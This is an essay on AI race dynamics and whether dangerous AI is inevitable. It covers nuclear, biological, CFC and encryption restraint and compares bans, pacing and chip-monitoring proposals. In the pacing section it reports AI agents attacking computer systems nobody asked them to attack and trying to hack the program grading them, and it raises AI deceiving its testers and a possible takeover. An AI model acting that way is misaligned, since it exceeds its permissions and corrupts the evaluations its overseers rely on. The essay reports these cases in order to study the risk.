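In an example with two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety and an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains 0.01 in expected value. The cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster if this team wins, which happens about half the time, so the team loses about 0.005. It therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

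They keep cutting until *s* is 0.5. A win is then worth only half as much, so a further cut would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005, and neither team has a reason to go on. The chance of a disaster is now 50 per cent. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle at

s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The result is bad for both teams in the example. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning and then a one-in-two chance that its AI works, which is worth 0.25. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5.

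The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, because losing to a rival matters less. Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

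Risk also depends on how much skill matters. If µ were 2, so that neglecting safety gave a team less of an advantage, two bitter rivals who knew neither their own capability nor each other's would take no risks. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

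These percentages aren't estimates for real companies or countries, and the model can't be evidence that somebody will inevitably build the AI, because it assumes so. It does show how teams can end up with a risk that all of them would make sacrifices to avoid, which gives them a reason to make an agreement if they can enforce it. The finding about knowledge concerns how capable each team is, so it doesn't count against an agreement's inspectors checking each team's precautions. The model doesn't examine the effects of that information.

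### Could everyone abstain?

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom matters. If Bell had lost interest in the telephone, Gray would probably have introduced much the same device. But neither man had any reason to hold back, so their case is weak evidence of what happens when everyone able to build something has a strong reason not to. Ogburn and Thomas could list only discoveries that somebody had made, so their list of 150 would omit anything that every scientist had chosen not to pursue.

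An inevitabilist can answer that people turn their attention to whatever gives them an advantage, and that if the advantage is large enough, somebody will always refuse to hold back. This is a better argument, but it depends on competition rather than the history of invention. Mechanize's other examples of failed control do little to support it. Catholic monarchs tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case the technology already existed, and governments were trying to keep it from people who wanted it. Copying a working machine is easier than inventing one. Even so, such controls can last a long time, as when China kept silk-making from spreading to the West for centuries. Nuclear weapons and cloning are closer tests of the argument, and their history is more mixed.

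*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to Mechanize for the Cosmos Institute, compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI systems to assist individual people. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations all reached. Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but not carts, although the Maya built excellent roads. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas.

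The Spanish eventually brought carts to Mexico, and an inevitabilist might say that this is how competition works. Drago objects that such a view can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that a technology that hasn't arrived is late and that one people gave up wasn't decisive. That is partly unfair, because Barnett and colleagues specify in advance that they mean technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. But they set no time limit, so they could describe even a century of successful restraint as a delay.

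The inevitability argument has a further weakness when the danger is extinction. Competition rewards groups that adopt useful technology, but an AI that killed everyone, including its makers, would be useful to nobody. Governments that became convinced they could not control superintelligence would have no military or economic reason to build it. The best reply is that not everyone will be convinced. If ten companies make ten different estimates of the danger, the most optimistic one may go ahead and put everyone at risk. This is a serious problem, but better evidence about the danger could reduce it, which is a reason to study the risk.

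### What people can change if it comes anyway

Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can delay a technology. They consider a generation without human cloning too short to prove anything, but a delay that long could be very valuable for AI. Suppose superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched today, and that research lowers this risk by a tenth of its remaining level each year, one of the rates Bostrom used in his work on timing. After 30 years the risk would be about 2 per cent. An inevitabilist could fairly reply that competition will allow only a short delay, or that researchers won't learn much until they have the real system to test. Both objections concern how much a delay would achieve, and they apply whether or not superintelligence is inevitable.

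People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is called differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which inventors could have had ready before the car. Drago's is renewable energy, since governments and investors supported wind and solar power until they could compete with fossil fuels on price. Mechanize exempts energy from its argument because energy has substitutes, but people had to create some of those substitutes on purpose. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers, or does one narrow task extremely well, could compete with full automation in the same way. He admits he can't guarantee this, and Mechanize's example of the cleaning robots is a good reason for doubt, because a tool that needs a human operator can do only as much as its operators have time for.

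Dafoe supports such efforts but told 80,000 Hours that they are harder than they look. Someone has to find two workable paths and foresee where each will lead, and anyone who could reliably find even one could build a great business on it. Companies might also have made the same advances anyway. For example, researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which companies now use to make their products helpful. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, the method might have arrived just a couple of years later. He would therefore concentrate on problems that companies have little reason to solve in time, such as AI that deceives the people testing it.

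The same technology can have different safeguards. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors for more than 6,200 reactor-years without a reactor accident, while poor design and management led to the Chernobyl disaster.

Some critics of Mechanize go further and argue that a few people and moments have an outsized effect on history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. A different officer might have started a nuclear war. The critics conclude that small differences add up over time and lead to very different histories.

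An inevitabilist can reply that Petrov had no effect on whether nuclear weapons existed. Small differences often don't change what gets invented, because someone else would have invented the same thing, as Gray would have invented the telephone without Bell. This seems a good answer about invention, but an inevitabilist who gives it concedes that people can affect how a technology is used, which matters most for survival. If one officer's judgement could decide whether a nuclear war took place, the arrival of a dangerous technology doesn't settle what happens next.

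### When the prediction affects the outcome

Believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. Suppose two rival countries would each value a world without superintelligence at 10, building it alone at 8, both building it at 4, and being the only one without it at 0. These numbers are invented, but they describe countries that would prefer to abstain if they could trust each other. A country that sees a 20 per cent chance of its rival building superintelligence abstains, because it expects 8 from abstaining and 7.2 from building. At a 40 per cent chance, those values become 6 and 6.4, so it builds. Persuading each government that the other will certainly go ahead therefore gives both a reason to race.

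The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, grants that the United States has a real reason not to fall behind China and Russia in military AI, but warns that giving in to this reasoning favours an arms race over arms control. He notes that people had come to regard smartphones as a fact of life until American schools began to ban them. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, similarly lists belief in technological determinism among the barriers to democratic control of technology.

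School bans are a weak comparison, since nobody stopped making phones and no school gains much by allowing them. A stronger reply to the general point is that if building superintelligence alone were worth 12 to each country instead of 8, each would build it whatever it expected the other to do, and optimism would change nothing. Dafoe adds that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where competition fully offsets it. So if the prediction is true, people should hear it, but overstating it can do harm because in some situations the overstatement makes it come true.

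Drago suspects that companies use the idea for a more immediate purpose, to attract staff. Very few people can do the most advanced AI research, and Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. If many of these researchers refused to work on full automation, it would probably come later. Drago compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who thought that revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. Someone can believe that an event is certain and still want it to happen sooner, so this isn't quite a contradiction.

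### From "it will come" to "hurry"

Inevitability alone doesn't establish what people should do. Everybody will die, for example, but that is no reason to die sooner. To conclude that people should hasten AI, Barnett and colleagues need to show that having it earlier would be better. They argue for this separately, writing that full automation would bring enormous wealth, as well as cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive.

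They cannot claim those benefits and also deny responsibility for the risks because someone else would have built the AI. If Mechanize's work makes AI arrive a year earlier, the company deserves some credit for the people earlier cures save, and some blame if there was too little time to make the AI safe. If its work makes no difference to the date, it deserves neither. Drago adds that people remain responsible for their choices whatever their incentives.

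He also notes that Barnett has described the downsides more fully elsewhere. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that this would happen within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, welfare and charity, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago doubts that governments would keep providing for people whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

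Barnett has said that AI could take power by force but probably won't, that a pause would not reduce the risk much, and that the lives AI could save justify accepting it. He is making the same kind of bet as the patient in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. Whether the bet is a good one depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much safer AI would become if people waited. Someone could be certain that AI will eventually be built and still not know either of these things.

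## Where dangerous technologies have been restrained

Delaying AI can make it safer only if people can sustain the delay. Governments and scientists have tried to restrain dangerous technologies since the 1940s, with mixed results. Almost every country stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly violated it on a very large scale.

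### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project. More than sixty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons.

A country that builds nuclear weapons gains protection against invasion, which gives its rivals a reason to build them too. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian reactors and fuel plants are not supplying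 weapons programmes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Asterisk's essay compares it in those years to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, so Iraq, a member, could run a secret weapons programme until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. Knox and Squassoni (2021) list these failures but report that most observers still mainly credit the treaty with halting the spread of nuclear weapons.

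Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired usable weapons. So about two-thirds of the countries that explored a programme never acquired weapons. One of the ten that did, South Africa, built half a dozen bombs and then dismantled them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason nuclear weapons have spread slowly. The Diplomat's *Why Nuclear Weapons Don't Spread Quickly* (2013) argues that bombs are much harder to build than people assume. Of the ten states that had started dedicated programmes since 1970, only three had succeeded, after an average of 17 years. Other countries, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection, so they had less need for their own weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread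 of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that nobody can observe a world without the treaty, but concludes that it probably made weapons harder to acquire and programmes easier to stop. Technical difficulty and the treaty also reinforce each other, because inspectors and foreign governments have more time to notice a programme that takes 17 years.

Limits on nuclear testing have held up better than their legal status would suggest. Countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions by 1996, when diplomats finished negotiating a complete ban, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions. But nine key states, including the United States, have not ratified the ban, so it is not legally in force and inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspicious site. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that a very small test might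 therefore escape detection. The United States accuses China of carrying out one in June 2020, and the available data neither confirm this nor rule it out. In late 2025 the American and Russian governments both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

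Arms control is in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document. The IAEA has not continuously monitored Iran's facilities since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in 2025. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits.

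Limiting the spread of these weapons has also not made the existing ones safe. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 was one of several near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In 1979, American warning screens showed a full Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would have been about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of a war is therefore weak evidence that governments have the risk under control.

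### Gene splicing and germ warfare

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the riskiest experiments of this kind.

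In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that researchers had paused. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for everyone it funded. A laboratory that ignored the pause might have published first, but it would have risked its grants and its reputation in a field where most people knew each other. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

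Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause research and add safeguards. It is weak evidence about whether they would give up something valuable, because the pause was short and the rewards were still available afterwards. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. This weakened the military little, because the United States had nuclear weapons, which were a better deterrent, and germs are slow and hard to aim.

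The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' trade secrets. The convention now has 190 members, but SIPRI describes its recent meetings as deadlocked.

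The treaty banning chemical weapons does have inspectors, and in 2023 they finished overseeing the destruction of every declared stockpile. But inspectors are much better at checking what a government declares than at finding what it hides. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, hid part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons.

### Cloning and edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned human cloning. No case of a cloned human has yet been confirmed. There is little reason to try, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else and most infertile couples have other options. The method was also plainly dangerous, as Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

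Heritable gene editing, changing an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit, has been harder to prevent. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a reliable way to keep it from his children, so the girls stood to gain little. The edits did not match the natural mutation He was trying to copy, and nobody knew what other effects they might have. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

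Several foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans but raised no public alarm, and the public learned of them only after the twins were born. Strong disapproval had kept nearly everyone else from trying, but one ambitious person was enough to break the rule. Embryo editing mainly endangers the edited children and their descendants, so the harm was limited. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so the rule may weaken further.

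### Spray cans and secret codes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country in the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

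A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have sold cheap CFCs to everyone else, but the protocol removed most of that gain by restricting trade with non-members. A fund also paid poorer countries to switch. Atmospheric measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

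The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because substitutes for CFCs were cheap, but the agreement itself helped to create some of those substitutes. Not all of them were ready in 1987, and the first version of the protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Once companies knew that the market would shrink, they looked harder for replacements, and some electronics makers found that they could clean circuit boards with water. The new substitutes made stricter limits affordable.

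American controls on encryption failed almost completely. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in about eight days using spare time on some 120 computers. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a warrant listen in. Few people wanted such a phone, and the government soon abandoned the chip.

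Strong encryption spread despite the government's export controls. Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon on computers around the world. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but it never charged Zimmermann, whom it investigated for three years. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. In 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. The failure probably did more good than harm, since online banking and shopping depend on strong encryption, so the case is evidence only about whether governments can control a technology, not whether they should.

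### The cases side by side

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, especially those for how large the advantage was.

| Case | Military or economic advantage | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | Fairly easy, except for hidden plants | A few dozen countries | Nine nuclear states, large arsenals |
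| Nuclear tests | Moderate for states with proven designs | Computer simulation | Easy, except for very small tests | Nuclear states | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |
| Biological weapons | Modest for nuclear states | Other weapons | Very hard | Many countries, perhaps some groups | Broad ban, one vast violation |
| Early gene splicing | Large but slow to arrive | Few | Moderate | Many laboratories | Short pause, then safeguards |
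| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Embryo screening | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories | Three known children, three people convicted |
| CFCs | Large for some industries | Good, after some delay | Easy | A few dozen manufacturers | Almost complete phase-out |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | Very hard | Anyone with a computer | Controls abandoned |

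No single column explains the outcomes. Nuclear weapons offered the largest advantage, yet governments limited them better than encryption. The difference seems to depend on how many people can make the technology and how easily others can see them doing it. Uranium plants are large and need rare equipment, whereas encryption software can be sent across a border in a second. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which studies nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, also stresses robust verification.

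It also matters who would receive the benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, three technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value. Reflecting sunlight might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but no company could collect more than a small fraction of that value. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts suspects that regulators held back nuclear power and these trials partly because they are blamed when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. Its biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it's unclear who could have captured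 the gains.

Disapproval among scientists can strongly restrain research while a field is small, but it can also disappear quickly. Climate scientists long treated research on cooling the planet as taboo. After the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

### Were the temptations too weak?

An inevitabilist can reply that people resisted only weak temptations, or have not resisted long enough to prove anything. Much of the table supports this. Cloning offers little, the Asilomar pause only delayed researchers, CFCs had replacements, and Nixon gave up a weapon he did not need.

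Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that technological development is inevitable, and Barnett and colleagues themselves call them the true test. They point out that many countries built them. But more countries considered building them and stopped, including some with no ally to protect them. Neutral Sweden dropped its programme in the 1960s. The rivals Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. But other governments have surely noticed that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and that Russia later invaded it.

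The inevitabilist has a stronger argument about invention. Governments restrained nuclear weapons only after somebody had built and used them. In none of the cases in the table did every capable country refuse to invent something that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage. If superintelligence offers that, there is no clear precedent for stopping it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention should be easier than preventing its spread, because innovation needs a rare combination of skill, money and stable institutions. The nuclear record is evidence against this. Mirror life may become an example of a prevented invention, though its benefits are small.

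The objection that restraint doesn't last is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted 58 years and the ozone agreement 39. Even if similar restraint on AI eventually failed, a delay that long could make AI much safer.

### The cases nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were. He has collected dozens of forgotten cases. Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the planning stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon meant to scatter radioactive material. American engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft.

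Not every abandoned project is an example of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and a bomb as large as Teller's would have had few military uses. Maas also lists early electric cars, which he says lost ground partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. He accepts that motives are hard to separate, and finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty obligations or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

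Researchers can also skew the sample by what they look for. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Readers can learn from such a collection how restraint works, but not how often, because it leaves out the failures. It also leaves out dangers, such as extinction, that people have a selfish reason to avoid.

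Some apparent successes may be undetected failures. Until 1989 an outsider could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. People can also only study the history of nuclear weapons in a world that survived them. Bleek's count avoids some of these problems because it starts with every country known to have explored the bomb, whatever it did next. A similar list of all the technologies that experts feared in, say, 1970 would be a better guide to AI than a collection of famous cases, though it would still miss secret projects.

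### Which cases AI resembles

AI resembles nuclear weapons in how much countries expect to gain from it and in the equipment it needs. Only a few companies can train the most capable systems, and the huge data centres of specialised chips they use are hard to hide. But private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) point to this difference and to the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules.

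Once an AI system has been trained, it becomes more like encryption software. Training it may take a data centre, but anyone who steals or downloads the finished model can copy it as easily as Zimmermann's program. Controls are therefore more likely to work before and during training than afterwards, and they will weaken if developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

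The main difficulty in inspecting AI, as with biological weapons, is telling dangerous work from harmless work. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing, which might expose company or military secrets. Fear of exposing such secrets helped to defeat a plan for biological weapons inspections in 2001.

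The Asilomar scientists were a small group who could lose their grants, and AI no longer has a community like that. Maas found that countries have tended to give up technologies that take a long time to build and earn nothing in the meantime, that belong to a single institution, or that the public dislikes. He judged in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these features. AI now earns large sums at every stage of development, so it fits the first description even less than it did then, but public dislike of it has grown a good deal.

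General AI has no substitute as good as the ones that replaced CFCs. Narrow systems that design drugs or check software might provide some of its benefits, and the ozone agreement suggests that firm limits would push companies to improve them. But nobody knows how much of the demand for general AI these systems could satisfy.

The harm from most of these technologies also grows with the number of people who use them. One factory making banned CFCs does little damage, and Kennedy would probably have considered only nine nuclear-armed countries in 2026 a good outcome. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a system of control would fail if even one country built one.

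## Ways of managing the risk

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. In 1900, for example, a government could have planned its cities around something other than the car, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or suburbs where people can't live without driving. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct cheaply, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

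AI leaves less time to respond than the car did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that four years ago AI could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The risk of extinction makes the dilemma worse, because the catastrophe itself might be the first clear proof of the harm.

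There are four main ways to respond. Prohibition acts early but may forbid something harmless. Pacing gives people more time to learn. Steering changes which technologies arrive first, and resilience limits the damage when something goes wrong.

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Agreement among all capable countries, with inspections | The technology's benefits | Somebody builds it in secret |
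| Pacing | Rules that bind every leading developer | Later benefits and a smaller lead over rivals | The delay is too short, or people waste it |
| Steering | Knowing which technologies will protect people | Money for things that may not sell | The research also helps attackers, or no defence exists |
| Resilience | Preparation for many kinds of disaster | Modest spending in many places | Nobody survives to recover |

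### Prohibition

In 2000, Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those for weapons treaties, and for scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. But a ban would be very hard to enforce because these technologies needed no large facilities, which was also why Joy feared them.

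A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce, since training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would let people keep using today's safe AI but forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed. Owners would have to register any group of more than 16 leading chips.

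In practice, one of those chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit, and a thousand hidden chips would take about a month. The thousand chips would use roughly 1.5 megawatts, as much as a thousand American homes, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellites can spot the giant data centres that companies now build but would probably miss that warehouse, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory. This is feasible for new chips, because a handful of plants make nearly all of them, but companies have already sold millions.

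Inspectors would also have to find out what registered chips are being used for. Training an AI model has usually required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions does not, so slowing the connections between groups of chips would hinder training more than ordinary use. The difference is smaller with newer training methods, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. Data centres could also log their work and let inspectors rerun random samples.

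The draft treaty also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would let a training run do more within the legal limit on computing. If these methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after four years a run at the limit could do what takes 81 times as much computing today. Research is harder to police than chips because a few people can do some of it with very little equipment, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

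In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Deciding what such a law should ban raises Collingridge's dilemma. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because developers may not know they have built one until it is running, but banning its precursors will also prohibit some useful and harmless products. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

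An American ban would not stop China, so at best it would allow more time to negotiate a treaty. Even a successful worldwide ban could end badly if it were lifted suddenly, because developers might by then have better chips and methods and could make several years' progress at once.

### Pacing

Amodei thinks that stopping AI is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But in September he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

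He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay is more useful once researchers have such models to study, which is a reason not to use up political support for one too early.

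*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Under the proposal, the government could block models that were too dangerous. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

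Anthropic also chose on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

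Postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods and run smaller experiments, so the postponed run starts from a better position and makes up most of the lost time.

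A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Anthropic has promised to try one of 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
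|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

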